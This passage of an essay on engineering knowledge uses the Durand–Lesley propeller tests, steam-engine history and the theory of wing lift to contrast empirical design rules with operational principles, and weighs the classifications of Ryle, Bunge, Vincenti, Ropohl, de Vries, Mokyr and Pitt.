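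Durand also reported that propellers with uniform pitch were generally a little more efficient than those with varying pitch. In 1918 Lesley noticed that friction in the apparatus drifted slightly during a run, and retested all the original propellers with a better procedure. *Experimental Research on Air Propellers, II* (Durand and Lesley, 1919) reports that some of the original peak efficiencies had been wrong by 1 to 3 per cent, and that the propellers with varying pitch were now somewhat more efficient. For one propeller, the error was 0.11 foot-pounds in a torque of about 4.4. The other comparisons still held. A good theory of blades might have made engineers suspicious of the original result, but they didn't have one, so only another measurement could correct it.

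The second round added 16 models, with new outlines, a half-hollowed face and a pitch of 1.1 diameters. Lesley also measured the pull of 67 propellers with no wind, as at the start of a take-off, and the braking effect of 12.

The experimenters relied on the operational principle to choose which features to vary. They knew that the blades act on the air, so they varied the pitch, width and section of the blades. They gave every model the same two coats of shellac and two of varnish, and did not test different colours. Without some idea of how a propeller works, they would have had no reason to choose five features over the many others that can differ between two pieces of wood.

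### From a model to a full-sized propeller

Model tests were useful only if their results applied to full-size propellers. Taylor writes in *Some Aspects of the Comparison of Model and Full-Scale Tests* that models are used because performance tests in free flight are difficult and aircraft designers cannot risk many mistakes. Durand applied model results to full-size propellers using dimensional analysis, which relies on the fact that both sides of a physical equation must have the same units.

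Suppose that the thrust T of a propeller of a given shape depends only on its diameter D, its revolutions per second n, its forward speed V and the density of the air ρ. Thrust is a force, which in metric units is kilograms times metres divided by seconds squared. The quantity ρn²D⁴ has the same units:

(kg/m³) × (1/s²) × m⁴ = kg·m/s²

Dividing the thrust by this quantity therefore gives a pure number. A pure number stays the same whether people measure in feet or metres, so it can depend only on other pure numbers. From D, n, V and ρ it is possible to form just one, apart from its own powers and multiples:

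J = V/(nD)

J, the advance ratio, is the distance the aircraft moves forward during one turn of the propeller (V/n), measured in propeller diameters. J also determines the angle at which the air approaches each part of the blade, so a model and a full-sized propeller of the same shape meet the air at the same angles when they run at the same J.

Power works similarly, with one more n and one more D. The results of a test can then go into two coefficients and an efficiency η:

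C_T = T/(ρn²D⁴)

C_P = P/(ρn³D⁵)

η = TV/P = J·C_T/C_P

Here P is the power the shaft delivers, and TV is the useful power, the pull multiplied by the speed. Durand and Lesley used these definitions in 1926. In the first report Durand divided by V² instead of n², but the reasoning is the same. For each shape, one curve of C_T against J and one of C_P against J replace separate tests at every diameter, speed and air density.

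Dimensional analysis does not give the shape of those curves, which has to be measured in the wind tunnel. Dimensional analysis also depends on a complete list of the conditions that matter. Durand counted some fifteen that might affect a propeller, including the viscosity of the air (its internal friction), the speed of sound and the stiffness of the wood. Each adds another pure number that ought to be the same for the model and the real propeller, and nobody can match them all. A model one third the size needs three times the wind speed to match the effect of viscosity, but the same wind speed to match the effect of the speed of sound, so only a full-sized model can match both.

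Durand left out viscosity because the air around a propeller is already so turbulent, and judged from experiments that the other effects were usually small. The scaling also held fairly well in a test meant instead to check whether a three-foot model was small enough for a wind stream five and a half feet across. Four propellers of the same shape, with diameters of 30, 36, 42 and 48 inches, gave nearly the same coefficients. Those of the 36-inch model were slightly high, which he attributed to a small difference in its shape. He concluded that the law for scaling up results must rest on experience. Although the law's algebra is exact, the decision about which effects to leave out is an empirical rule.

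### Choosing a propeller

Durand worked through an example for a propeller shaped like model No. 1, with a pitch of 0.9 and narrow, straight, flat-faced blades. It is 8 feet across and turns 1,200 times a minute on an aircraft flying at 72 miles an hour at a height of 3,000 feet. Since 72 miles an hour is 105.6 feet per second and 1,200 turns a minute is 20 per second,

J = 105.6/(20 × 8) = 0.66

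From the model's curves at that value, he obtained a thrust of 347 pounds, a torque of 393 pound-feet, a power of about 90 horsepower and an efficiency of 0.742. In the notation above, C_T is about 0.096 and C_P about 0.085. The three-foot model reaches the same J in a 40-mile-an-hour wind at roughly 1,780 turns a minute. In air of ordinary density near the ground, it then produces about 16 pounds of thrust, from which a designer can predict the full-size propeller's 347 pounds.

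A designer usually starts with the aircraft and engine and has to find the propeller. As an illustration, suppose the engine turns at 1,200 revolutions a minute and the undercarriage leaves room for a propeller 8 feet across. The choice is between three narrow, flat-faced propellers with curved outlines and uniform pitch, which differ only in how steep that pitch is. These are their efficiencies in Lesley's retests, with the flying speeds that correspond to each J on this aircraft:

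| Pitch ÷ diameter | J = 0.50 (55 mph) | J = 0.65 (71 mph) | J = 0.80 (87 mph) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (No. 11) | 0.71 | 0.56 | no value given |
| 0.7 (No. 7) | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 (No. 3) | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.81 |

For an aircraft that cruises at 71 miles an hour, the middle propeller is narrowly the best of the three. At 87 miles an hour the steepest is better, and with 90 horsepower at the shaft it would deliver about 11 horsepower more useful power than the middle one. The shallowest does reasonably well at 55 miles an hour but badly at 71, because the aircraft is approaching the speed at which that propeller stops producing thrust. The operational principle implies that every propeller has such a speed, and engineers find it by measurement. In a modern demonstration by the video journal JoVE, a propeller 18 inches across with a pitch of 8 inches produced thrust up to a J of about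 0.6 and acted as an air brake beyond it.

The propeller must also suit the engine. If an engine produces only 80 horsepower at 1,200 revolutions a minute, it cannot turn Durand's 8-foot propeller at that rate in the conditions of his example. The power required grows with the fifth power of the diameter, so reducing the diameter to 7.8 feet would lower it to about 79 horsepower if C_P stayed the same. But a smaller diameter also changes J, so the designer has to check the curves again. Durand drew logarithmic charts for solving such problems with a ruler, but designers still found the data awkward to apply.

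Munk (1924), in *Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests*, divided the speed of the air behind the propeller and the speed of the blade tips by the flying speed, then plotted one ratio against the other. Over the range that matters in flight, the results of each test fell on a straight line. Its slope depended chiefly on the effective width of the blades, and its position on their effective pitch. A designer could estimate both for a new propeller of a similar type and calculate its performance without consulting the charts. The line came from the data, although Munk was also examining the accepted physical explanation of propellers.

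Designers used the catalogue for many years, and according to Painter it had even more impact after the 1930s, when it became possible to change a propeller's pitch in flight. This is probably because a pilot with a fixed-pitch propeller is limited to one row of the table, while a pilot who can change the pitch can move between rows as the aircraft speeds up.

### How the models compared with flight

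Lesley tested five full-sized propellers on a VE-7 biplane at Langley Field in Virginia in the summer of 1924, and Durand tested models of them at Stanford. The aircraft had no balance for measuring thrust, so Lesley inferred it. The crew first glided with the propeller turning just fast enough to produce almost no thrust, and the steepness of the glide gave the drag of the aircraft. They then flew under power at speeds from 50 to 135 miles an hour. In each flight, the thrust had to equal the drag plus the part of the weight that acted along the flight path. To find the power, Lesley relied on ground tests of the engine before and after the flights.

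Durand and Lesley (1926), in *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight*, found that efficiencies in flight were close to those of the models, but that thrust and power were both 6 to 10 per cent higher than the models had indicated. Efficiency depends on the ratio of the two, so most of the difference cancelled out. The measurements were rough, since the angle of the flight path was uncertain by half a degree, which could cause an error of up to 4 per cent in the thrust, and the engine lost about 3.5 per cent of its power over the summer. Durand and Lesley still thought the difference was too large and too consistent to be accidental. A designer could allow for it, without knowing the cause, by adding about 8 per cent to the thrust and power from the charts.

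That correction would not have been safe for every propeller. In *Characteristics of Five Propellers in Flight*, Crowley and Mixson (1927) tested another set on the same type of aircraft with a different engine, and measured efficiencies consistently lower than in model tests. They thought the main cause was probably the higher speed of the blade tips. In Durand's example, the tips of the full-sized propeller move at about 500 feet per second and those of the model at about 280, although J is the same for both. The compression of the air, which Durand had left out of his scaling law, matters more as the tips approach the speed of sound, roughly 1,100 feet per second. Engineers who knew only the charts would have had no warning of this, but they could have learned where to look from Durand's list of omitted conditions.

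### Flush rivets and flying qualities

Vincenti's chapter on flush riveting covers the years 1930 to 1950. A flush rivet has a conical head that sits in a matching recess, and the hard part is making the recess. Workers can cut it into the sheet or press the sheet into a dimple, which is necessary when the metal is too thin to cut.

The angle of the cone affects which method is possible. For example, if a rivet has a shank 0.125 inches thick and a head 0.225 inches across, the head is about 0.062 inches deep when the sides of the cone meet at 78 degrees and about 0.042 inches deep when they meet at 100 degrees. A sheet 0.050 inches thick has room for the 100-degree head but not the 78-degree one. American manufacturers used several angles before they settled on 100 degrees.

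Engineers can calculate the depth of a rivet head from geometry. Manufacturers learned largely by making aircraft how sharply a worker can dimple a particular alloy before it cracks, and how far a head can stand above the surface before the extra drag is worth the cost of removing it. They wrote some of this knowledge into specifications, but some remained in the riveters' manual skill.

To design for flying qualities, engineers needed to know what pilots wanted. An inherently stable aircraft returns to steady flight by itself after a gust. Aerodynamic theory lets an engineer calculate whether a design will do this, but not whether pilots will want it to. An aircraft with little stability needs the pilot's constant attention, while a very stable one resists turning. Vincenti's 1988 article in Invention & Technology, "How Did It Become Obvious That An Airplane Should Be Inherently Stable?",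 traces the eventual agreement on stability to human needs, experience and technological compromise.

To turn pilots' wishes into specifications, engineers fitted aircraft with instruments that recorded how far and how hard the pilot moved the controls and how the aircraft responded. They then compared these records with the pilots' opinions of each aircraft, looking for measurable quantities that correlated with approval. One was "stick force per g", the pull on the stick needed for each additional g of acceleration. Suppose, with invented figures, that fighter pilots like 3 to 8 pounds per g, find 20 exhausting, and distrust 1 because a careless movement could overload the wings. A designer can calculate the figure for a proposed tail and, if it falls outside the range pilots like, change the tail before anyone builds it.

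The calculation depends on knowing how a tail controls an aircraft. The range from 3 to 8 depends on pilots' arms and preferences, so even a complete description of the aircraft's parts would not include it. The range also differs between pilots, because a transport pilot seldom has to turn sharply and can tolerate a much heavier stick.

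## Where the distinction came from and who disputes it

Ancient Greek philosophers already distinguished knowing that a practice works from knowing why it works. Modern writers usually cite the contrast between *episteme*, roughly scientific knowledge, and *techne*, roughly the knowledge of a craft. But techne meant more than skill. Stacey and colleagues note that the Greeks thought the practical side of a craft needed an "account", or theoretical understanding, to support it. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates refuses to count cookery as a techne because cooks work from experience and cannot explain why their dishes have the effects they do. Aristotle, at the start of the *Metaphysics*, compares people who know from experience that a remedy helped certain patients with people who also know why it helped. The contrast between empirical design rules and operational principles is therefore closer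 to the Greek contrast between experience and techne than to the more famous one between techne and episteme.

### Ryle on knowing how and knowing that

The modern discussion takes the terms "knowing that" and "knowing how" from the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who used them in a lecture of 1946 and in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). Knowing that is knowledge of facts, which a person can state, and knowing how is a learned ability, such as playing chess well. Ryle opposed the belief that acting intelligently means first consulting a rule in the mind and then applying it. He argued that consulting a rule is itself something a person can do well or badly. If doing it well meant consulting another rule first, the person would need a third rule, and so on, and would never act. Ryle concluded that knowing how is not a form of knowing that.

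In the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Philosophy of Engineering* (2010), the philosopher of science Peter Lipton adds that neither kind of knowledge guarantees the other. A good cyclist may be unable to describe the physics of cycling, and a physicist who can describe it may be unable to ride.

Writers on technology soon borrowed these terms. Pitt (2001) reports that Vincenti linked technology with knowing how and science with knowing that. The match is poor, at least for the two kinds of knowledge discussed here. Durand and Lesley's propeller table consists of statements that anyone can write down and learn, so it is knowing that, as is the account of how a propeller works. The craftsmen used knowing how, in Ryle's sense, when they shaped sugar pine to fit a template. Stacey and colleagues avoid the confusion by keeping "know-how" for learned skills and using "how-to knowledge" for procedures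 that people can state.

### Bunge on technology as applied science

Mario Bunge, a philosopher at McGill University in Montreal, wrote *Technology as Applied Science* (1966), whose title became the slogan that Vincenti opposed. Bunge complained that philosophers neglected technology because they mistook it for a craft without theory, so he was not belittling engineers by calling it applied science.

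Radder (2019), in *Science, Technology, and the Science-Technology Relationship*, sets out Bunge's position. For Bunge, pure science uses scientific theories and method to know more, while applied science, or technology, uses them to increase welfare and power. His example was that the study of cells is pure science and cancer research is applied science. He classed practical work without scientific theory or method as an art or craft, so by his definition Roman engineering was not technology.

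On this view, laws are the foundation of rules. If it is a law that A produces B, someone who wants B has a reason to do A, and someone who wants to avoid B has a reason not to. Each usable law gives two rules. *Ethics and Praxiology as Technologies* (Bunge, 1999) illustrates this with a supposed law that crime rises in proportion to unemployment. A government that wants less crime should create jobs, and one that wants more crime should ignore unemployment.

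Bunge did not think that a rule follows from a law by logic alone. Kornwachs, in *A Formal Theory of Technology?*, explains the reason by comparing how people evaluate the two. In standard logic, "if A, then B" is false only when A happens without B, and it counts as true whenever A does not happen. A rule is effective or ineffective instead of true or false, and nobody can tell which if nobody has tried it:

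| Does someone do A? | Does B happen? | Law: "if A, then B" | Rule: "to get B, do A" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | True | Effective |
| Yes | No | False | Ineffective |
| No | Yes | True | Unknown |
| No | No | True | Unknown |

A rule's success does not show that the law behind it is true either. Telescope makers use geometrical optics, which treats light as travelling in straight lines, although wave optics is closer to the truth. They also depend on skill in grinding lenses, which no theory supplies. Bunge concluded that a working telescope cannot justify the theory its makers used. He was right, and the same reasoning applies to the pump designer who believes that a vacuum sucks.

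Historians objected that many important inventions, including steam engines, mechanical clocks and methods of working metal, owed nothing to scientific theory. Radder points out that a defender of Bunge could reply in two ways. The first is to define technology as applied science, so that an early clock is not technology. No historical case could then count against the view, but it would no longer explain how clockmakers got their knowledge. The second is to argue that some of these inventors used the scientific method even though they had no scientific theory to apply.

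The propeller tests are hard to reconcile with the second reply. Durand varied one feature at a time, measured the results and had them checked, so by the 1966 definition he was applying the scientific method. But Bunge wrote in 1999 that every technological rule rests on a scientific law and that rules of thumb belong to the crafts. No law known to Durand gave the efficiency of model No. 7 at a particular advance ratio. By the 1999 standard, the table is closer to a craftsman's rule of thumb than to technology, even though it came from a decade of controlled experiments. Bunge's scheme does not easily accommodate a rule that people established rigorously but could not derive from a known law.

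### Layton, Constant and Vincenti

The American historian Edwin Layton argued in "Technology as Knowledge" (1974) that technologists have their own body of thought. He described technology as a spectrum, with ideas at one end, techniques and things at the other, and design in between. In a 1987 presidential address, which Pitt quotes, he called technological knowledge "knowledge of how to do or make things" and basic science a more general form of knowing.

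Other historians were reaching similar conclusions. Meijers and de Vries (2009), in *Empirical Studies*, describe John Staudenmaier's survey of articles in the journal *Technology and Culture*. He found that technologists use scientific concepts but also have their own theories, skills and data, and that these data do more than help to develop scientific theories. In *A Neglected Topic*, another part of the same chapter, they report two reasons the historian and philosopher Rachel Laudan gave for philosophers' lack of interest in technological knowledge. If technology only applies science, it contains no separate knowledge to study. And some of what technologists know is tacit, which makes it hard to study.

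The idea of normal design is based on Edward Constant's "normal technology". In *The Origins of the Turbojet Revolution* (1980), he used the term for what a community of engineers does most of the time, improving an accepted type of device or adapting it to more demanding conditions. In the 1930s, this included making piston engines lighter and more powerful, but not developing the jet. Constant modelled the term on Thomas Kuhn's "normal science", as Vincenti acknowledges in *Engineering Knowledge, Type of Design, and Level of Hierarchy*.

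For Kuhn, normal science depends on exemplars, solved problems that scientists imitate. Scientists choose new problems that resemble the solved ones and try similar solutions, so they behave as if they shared a rule book, although none exists. Kuhn doubted that exemplars would work as well in engineering. Lipton explains that scientists can often choose problems that suit their methods, whereas governments and companies choose problems for engineers. An engineer may have to depart from familiar solutions because the customer wants something unfamiliar. Lipton therefore expects the contrast between normal and revolutionary periods to be weaker in engineering, which is another reason to treat normal and radical design as the ends of a scale.

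Vincenti's book of 1990 took Constant's idea from the level of a whole industry down to the work of a designer. Pitt reproduces the five levels into which Vincenti divided a design project:

1. defining the project, by turning a military or commercial wish into a technical problem;
2. laying out the aircraft as a whole;
3. designing major components, such as the wing or the landing gear;
4. dividing each component by engineering discipline, for example into the aerodynamics and the structure of the wing;
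5. solving highly specific problems, such as the choice of a wing section.

Designers move up and down these levels repeatedly, because a decision about the wing section can force a change in the whole layout. A project can also be radical at one level and normal at another. The designers of an early jet aircraft had to accommodate an unfamiliar engine, but could use an established type of landing gear. Vincenti's 1992 article combined the type of design and the level of the hierarchy. He described the article as a repackaging of the book's ideas with nothing essentially new, but he thought it made their structure clearer, and he added a diagram to summarise them.

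Vincenti classified engineering knowledge by source as well as by subject matter. Stacey and colleagues list his seven sources as transfer from science, invention, theoretical research, experimental research, design practice, production, and direct trial. The distinction matters here because something is an operational principle because of its content, but an empirical design rule because of how it is supported. A designer may arrive at an operational principle by reasoning or by accident, and an empirical design rule may be about almost anything.

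### Other ways of dividing the same knowledge

Günter Ropohl, a German philosopher of technology, wrote *Knowledge Types in Technology* at the invitation of editors who wanted a response to Vincenti. He distinguishes five types of knowledge. Technological laws are scientific laws that engineers have adapted to technical processes. Functional rules specify what to do to get a certain result in given circumstances, and structural rules concern how components fit and work together. Technical know-how is skill. Socio-technical understanding covers the relations between a device, its users and society. A propeller designer needs it when considering whether an airport's neighbours will tolerate the noise. Ropohl thought that Vincenti had left this type out, and Stacey and colleagues agree that Vincenti's list should include it.

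De Vries drew up four types from Else Kooi's work on microchips:

- *Physical nature knowledge* is knowledge of what a material or device is like. Kooi knew that silicon oxide takes up about twice the volume of the silicon it forms from.
- *Functional nature knowledge* is knowledge of what something can do for people, such as the use of a coating as a mask.
- *Means-ends knowledge* is the ability to judge whether something suits a purpose. Because the oxide sank halfway into the silicon, it left a flat surface, and Kooi knew that flatness was what a chip needed.
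- *Action knowledge* is knowledge of which steps lead to the result.

De Vries intended these types as an alternative to Vincenti's and wanted to connect them with the philosophy of action. He borrowed the contrast between physical and functional nature from a research programme on the "dual nature" of artefacts. Philosophers in that programme, such as Kroes in *Technological Explanations*, distinguish an object's structure from its function.

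The economic historian Joel Mokyr made a simpler division in *The Gifts of Athena* (2002). Propositional knowledge consists of beliefs about nature, including scientific theories and the observations of farmers and mechanics. Prescriptive knowledge consists of instructions for doing things. Every technique rests on some propositional knowledge, which Mokyr calls its epistemic base. When this base is at its narrowest, people know only that the technique works.

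Mokyr argued that techniques with a narrow base are hard to improve or adapt to new conditions, because people do not know what to change and have to search by trial and error. He used this to help explain why inventions before the Industrial Revolution rarely led to continuous progress. In one of his examples, canning, the French confectioner Nicolas Appert preserved food around 1800 by sealing it in jars and boiling them, half a century before Louis Pasteur's work on microbes. Because people did not know what the boiling did, they could not work out how much heat a different food or a larger container would need.

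Kornwachs calls this condition "know how without know why" and emphasises that people can pass on and use such knowledge successfully. This is compatible with Mokyr's claim, which is about extending a technique rather than repeating it. But Durand and Lesley's tests limit that claim, because systematic measurement let engineers choose propellers for aircraft not yet built, as long as conditions stayed within the tested range.

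The propeller table shows how differently these schemes divide the same knowledge. Among these writers, only Vincenti studied the Stanford tests closely, so the other entries follow from each writer's definitions:

| Scheme | The propeller table | The account of how a propeller works |
|---|---|---|
| Ryle | Knowing that | Knowing that |
| Bunge | A result of scientific method with no law behind it | Application of the laws of mechanics |
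| Vincenti | Quantitative data | Fundamental design concept |
| Ropohl | Functional rule, when a designer uses it to get a certain performance | Technological law and structural rule |
| De Vries | Physical nature knowledge, and means-ends knowledge when a designer judges a propeller's suitability | Mainly functional nature knowledge |
| Mokyr | Propositional knowledge, with prescriptive instructions for choosing a propeller | Propositional knowledge |

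Ryle and Mokyr put the table and the explanation in the same class, while Vincenti separates them. They differ in how they classify knowledge more than in what they believe about propellers. Ryle asked whether a person knows a fact or has an ability, and Mokyr asked whether a piece of knowledge is a description of nature or an instruction. Neither question depends on whether anyone can explain the device.

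Stacey and colleagues cite the philosopher Wybo Houkes's point that engineers can easily convert descriptions into instructions and vice versa, which is a further difficulty for classifications that separate the two. "At an advance ratio of 0.65, this propeller is 78 per cent efficient" is a description, and "For an efficiency of 78 per cent at an advance ratio of 0.65, use this propeller" is an instruction, but both rest on the same wind-tunnel test. An explanation of how the blades produce thrust would add something that neither sentence contains, so rules and operational principles differ in more than phrasing.

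### Objections to Vincenti's scheme

Vincenti admitted that his categories overlap, and a single propeller calculation can involve three of them. The calculation that treats each slice of a blade as a small wing uses an operational principle, a theoretical tool, and measured data on wing sections. This overlap is tolerable if the list is a reminder of what designers need to know, but it would be a serious fault if someone used the list to measure how much of engineering each kind of knowledge accounts for, because the answer would depend on arbitrary decisions about where to put mixed cases.

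The cases also come from one industry in one period. Stacey and colleagues observe that design now depends heavily on standard software and elaborate computational models, and that aerospace regulators require particular methods. De Vries partly answers this objection. He applied Vincenti's categories to microchips and found a use for most of them, though quantitative data hardly appeared. Kooi took measurements, but mostly to learn whether there was more or less of something, not exactly how much. The propeller cases may therefore make precise measurement look more typical of engineering than it is.

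Efficiency curves are harder to classify when they come from a computer simulation instead of a wind tunnel. The software divides the air around the blades into small cells and calculates the flow through each one. It usually cannot follow every small eddy, so it represents turbulence with simplified equations whose constants come partly from experiments. The resulting curve depends on both physical laws and fitted numbers, and classifying it requires working out which of its features depend on which. Vincenti's cases offer little help with this, although the corrected blade calculations of the 1920s already combined physical laws with fitted numbers.

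Stacey and colleagues make a more fundamental objection, that methods have no place in the scheme. They define a method as an explicit statement of the steps a person or team should follow to achieve a certain kind of result. One example is failure modes and effects analysis, in which engineers list the ways a product could fail and assess how likely and serious each failure is, and whether anyone would detect it. Some methods are calculations that always give the same answer from the same input. Others produce results that depend on the engineers' skill, and some mainly organise the work.

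Stacey and colleagues consider the three of Vincenti's categories where methods might belong. Theoretical tools are what engineers reason with, whereas a method specifies when and how to use them. Practical considerations include rules of thumb, but these concern what the design should be like, not how to do the design work. Design instrumentalities come closest, since Vincenti included some procedures there. But the ones he mentioned were very general habits of problem-solving, and he said he included the category more for balance than for completeness. They conclude that methods need a seventh category.

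This is a good reason to extend Vincenti's list, but it is a weaker objection to the contrast between operational principles and empirical design rules. Both concern the device, while a method concerns the people designing it, so the contrast can be right even if it leaves methods out. People can also ask whether they trust a method because it has worked or because they understand why it works. One of Stacey's co-authors saw a company apply Six Sigma, a set of methods for reducing variation in manufacturing, to communication between its designers. The staff measured the distances between desks, and the company said it had learned something useful. The method's success in factories gave little reason to expect this, just as propeller tests at low tip speeds gave little reason to trust the charts at high ones.

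### Pitt on what makes it knowledge

All these classifications rest on the assumption that their contents are knowledge. Philosophers have traditionally defined knowledge as justified true belief, and rules fit that definition badly. A safety factor of 1.5, for example, may be wise or excessive, but it is odd to call it true. De Vries wrote in 2005 that truth is a problematic condition for technical norms, rules and standards, partly because they refer to things that do not exist yet.

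Pitt takes his standard for knowledge from the American pragmatists. An individual's claim becomes knowledge when the appropriate community endorses it by agreed standards, which are ultimately judged by whether they lead to successful action. Pitt argues that engineering meets this test better than science does. Scientists aim to explain, and when they replace a theory, its explanations fail with it. Engineers aim to complete a task, and they record what works in handbooks that people can use in other fields and countries. Critics call this "cookbook engineering", but Pitt replies that a good cookbook lets anyone prepare a good meal.

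Pitt is right that a table can outlast the theories of its time. Durand and Lesley's measurements did not become useless when aerodynamic theory improved. But he exaggerates how secure handbooks are. Within a few years, Lesley's retests reversed one of the original findings, about uniform and varying pitch. Pitt also says that a handbook works anywhere as long as the user allows for the relevant "contingencies", and much of his argument depends on this condition. High tip speed was such a contingency for propellers, and a designer could not have learned of it from the charts.

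He goes further and suggests that whatever works must be true in some sense. A lottery example that Lipton used in discussing scientific theories shows why this is risky. Suppose a ticket has eight digits and the first two match the draw. The ticket has passed a severe test, since 99% of tickets fail it. But a million of the 100 million possible tickets pass, and only one of them will win. Similarly, an explanation can pass tests that eliminate most false explanations and still be false, if enough false ones remain.

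This hardly matters for a propeller table. The designer needs the figures to be right near the test conditions, and success there is direct evidence that they are. An operational principle is a larger claim. For example, years of accurate timekeeping do not support the theory that a clock's wooden case keeps it regular, but removing the case would test it. Pitt's standard can therefore apply to both kinds of knowledge, but different actions count as a success for each.

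### A difference of kind or of degree

Radder makes the most general case for a difference of degree, arguing that Bunge's line between science and technology is much less sharp than it looks. Scientists rarely test a fundamental theory directly. To apply quantum mechanics to a real laser, they build models, make convenient approximations, and use results from other experiments for some values they cannot calculate. Radder cites the philosopher Nancy Cartwright's finding that physicists used at least six models of a single effect, the natural broadening of spectral lines, and treated them as complementary. Bunge considered such shortcuts typical of technology. Scientists also design apparatus, so design does not separate the two fields, as Layton had thought it did.

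Radder's argument is convincing, but it concerns the difference between physicists and engineers rather than the difference between operational principles and empirical rules. A physicist who fits a constant to data has an empirical rule, and one who explains how a laser's mirrors and gas produce a beam has an operational principle. These examples show only that neither is exclusive to engineering.

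Mokyr's epistemic base challenges the distinction more directly, because it can be wider or narrower without any obvious break. The propeller again provides examples. Durand's charts give measured performance with no explanation. Munk's straight line also came from the data, but he related it to the width and pitch of the blades. The slice-by-slice calculation uses an account of how each part of the blade acts, together with corrections that nobody could derive. Each method relies more than the one before on knowing how a propeller works, and there is no point at which the guidance suddenly stops being empirical.

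The pieces that make up such guidance differ in kind. In his work on microchips, Kooi found narrow ribbons along the edges of his structures where the silicon had not oxidised. According to de Vries, he suggested that nitrogen had moved out of the coating and formed new nitride there, which blocked the oxygen, and experiments confirmed this. His remedy was to etch for longer than seemed necessary, so that the acid also removed the hidden nitride. He got the idea from earlier occasions when he had over-etched and the ribbons had not appeared. Those occasions would have given him a reason to etch for longer even if the explanation had been wrong, but they could not have made the explanation correct, because it was a claim about what the nitrogen did.

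The same test applies to the propeller calculation. If engineers had discovered that blades do not act like wings, they would have lost their reason for adding the slices together. But they could still have used the corrected formula, as a summary of the measurements, for propellers like the 80 they had tested.

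## What each kind of knowledge can do without the other

The slice-by-slice propeller calculation also relied on laws of air flow, which belong to a third kind of knowledge, the scientific theory of the phenomena a device uses. Such a theory describes how those phenomena behave, whether or not anyone uses them. For the clock, the pendulum formula is theory, the account of how the parts together keep time is the operational principle, and what clockmakers have learned about oil is a design rule.

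People who say that engineers built something without understanding it often fail to distinguish between theory, operational principles and empirical design rules. Engineers who lack only the theory can still reason about what each part does, but engineers who have only rules cannot.

### Steam engines before thermodynamics

Thomas Newcomen, an English ironmonger, built a steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of a mine. Pump rods hung from one end of a rocking beam, and a piston in an upright cylinder hung from the other. The engine worked as follows:

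1. The weight of the pump rods pulls the piston up, and steam from a boiler fills the cylinder.
2. A jet of cold water condenses the steam and leaves a partial vacuum.
3. The atmosphere pushes the piston down, so the beam lifts the pump rods.
4. Fresh steam enters and the cycle starts again.

This meets all four parts of the test for an operational principle. It implies, for instance, that the engine will weaken if air collects in the cylinder, because cold water condenses steam but not air. Early engines did stall this way, and the remedy was a valve through which incoming steam blew the air out.

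Newcomen could draw on seventeenth-century experiments showing that the atmosphere exerts pressure. Nobody had a theory of how heat produces work, but engineers improved the engine without one. In the early 1770s John Smeaton varied the features of a small experimental engine one at a time and drew up a table of good proportions. His engines did nearly twice as much work per bushel of coal as typical ones, though they worked in the same way.

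James Watt, an instrument maker at the University of Glasgow, improved the engine by changing how it worked. In 1763 he was repairing a model of Newcomen's engine that would make only a few strokes before it ran out of steam. He found that most of the steam went into reheating the cylinder, which the cold jet chilled at every stroke. The cylinder had to be hot when steam filled it and cold when the steam condensed. In 1765 Watt thought of condensing the steam in a separate vessel so that the cylinder could stay hot. His engines eventually used roughly a third as much coal as an ordinary Newcomen engine. Smeaton could have refined his table for years without reaching this design, because the table covered only parts that existing engines already had.

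Watt's idea did not specify how closely the piston had to fit. Newcomen had sealed his piston with a layer of water on top, but in a hot cylinder any water that leaked past would boil, so Watt needed a much better fit. He patented the condenser in 1769, but his first commercial engines did not start work until 1776, after the ironmaster John Wilkinson had devised a machine that bored large cylinders accurately.

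The theory came later still. Vincenti told Invention & Technology that thermodynamics began when people tried to explain and calculate the performance of steam engines that others had already built. Shapere (1998), in *Building on What We Have Learned*, considers it easy to see that many scientific ideas developed from technological innovations. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot argued that the most work anyone can get from a given amount of heat depends only on the temperatures between which the engine operates. It makes no difference whether the engine uses steam, air or something else. In the form that physicists worked out from about 1850,

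maximum efficiency = 1 − T_cold/T_hot

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine with steam at 100 degrees Celsius (373 kelvins) and a condenser at 40 degrees (313 kelvins) can turn at most 16 per cent of its heat into work. With steam at 200 degrees, the limit rises to 34 per cent. Watt's engines managed only a few per cent.

Nobody could have obtained these limits from Newcomen's principle or Smeaton's table. Engineers learned from the limits how much improvement was still possible and that hotter steam was the way to achieve it. The limits also applied to engines not yet invented. Rudolf Diesel started from Carnot's reasoning when he designed his engine in the 1890s, although the cycle of the engine he finally built differed greatly from Carnot's ideal.

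This history shows that practice can precede theory, which is the lesson usually drawn from it, including by defenders of deep learning. But Newcomen and Watt knew what every part of their engines was for. Carnot's theory was partly wrong, because he assumed that heat passes through an engine without any loss, but his conclusion about temperatures still held after others abandoned that assumption. Cornish engineers were already using high-pressure steam, which is hotter, before Carnot gave them a reason for it.

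### Wings and the dispute about lift

George Cayley defined the function of an aeroplane's wing without settling how air pushes on it. Experts were still arguing about that long after powered flight began. Bloor's *The Enigma of the Aerofoil* (2011) follows the dispute from 1909 to 1930. The British, led by the physicist Lord Rayleigh, studied discontinuous flow, in which air breaks away from the edges of a wing and leaves a region of dead air behind it. German researchers, led by Ludwig Prandtl at Göttingen, developed the theory of circulation.

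Circulation, written Γ, is a measure of the air's net motion around a wing. To find it, draw a closed loop around the wing, multiply the length of each small step along the loop by the air's speed in that direction, and add up the results. University of Iowa's *Circulation Lift* (2025) gives the definition as

Γ = ∮ V · ds

Suppose that a thin wing measures c from front to back, and that air flows past at speed V + u/2 above it and V − u/2 below it. A loop that runs backwards along the top and forwards along the bottom gives

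Γ = (V + u/2)c − (V − u/2)c = uc

Faster air has a lower pressure, by Bernoulli's law. If ρ is the density of the air, the pressure below the wing exceeds the pressure above it by

½ρ(V + u/2)² − ½ρ(V − u/2)² = ρVu

Multiplying this by c gives the lift on each unit length of the wing:

L' = ρVΓ

The German Wilhelm Kutta and the Russian Nikolai Joukowski found this formula independently. It holds far more generally than the derivation above suggests, since for a given circulation, as the University of Texas lecture notes point out, the shape of the wing makes no difference. But the formula is useless to anyone who does not know Γ, and in an ideal fluid without friction any value of Γ is possible. Aerodynamicists choose one by requiring the air to leave the wing's sharp rear edge smoothly, a requirement that Hayashibara (2025), in *Lecture Note for Aerodynamics*, calls the Kutta condition.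 With any other value, the air would have to whip round the edge at infinite speed. For a thin flat wing tilted at an angle α, the condition gives

Γ = πcV sin α

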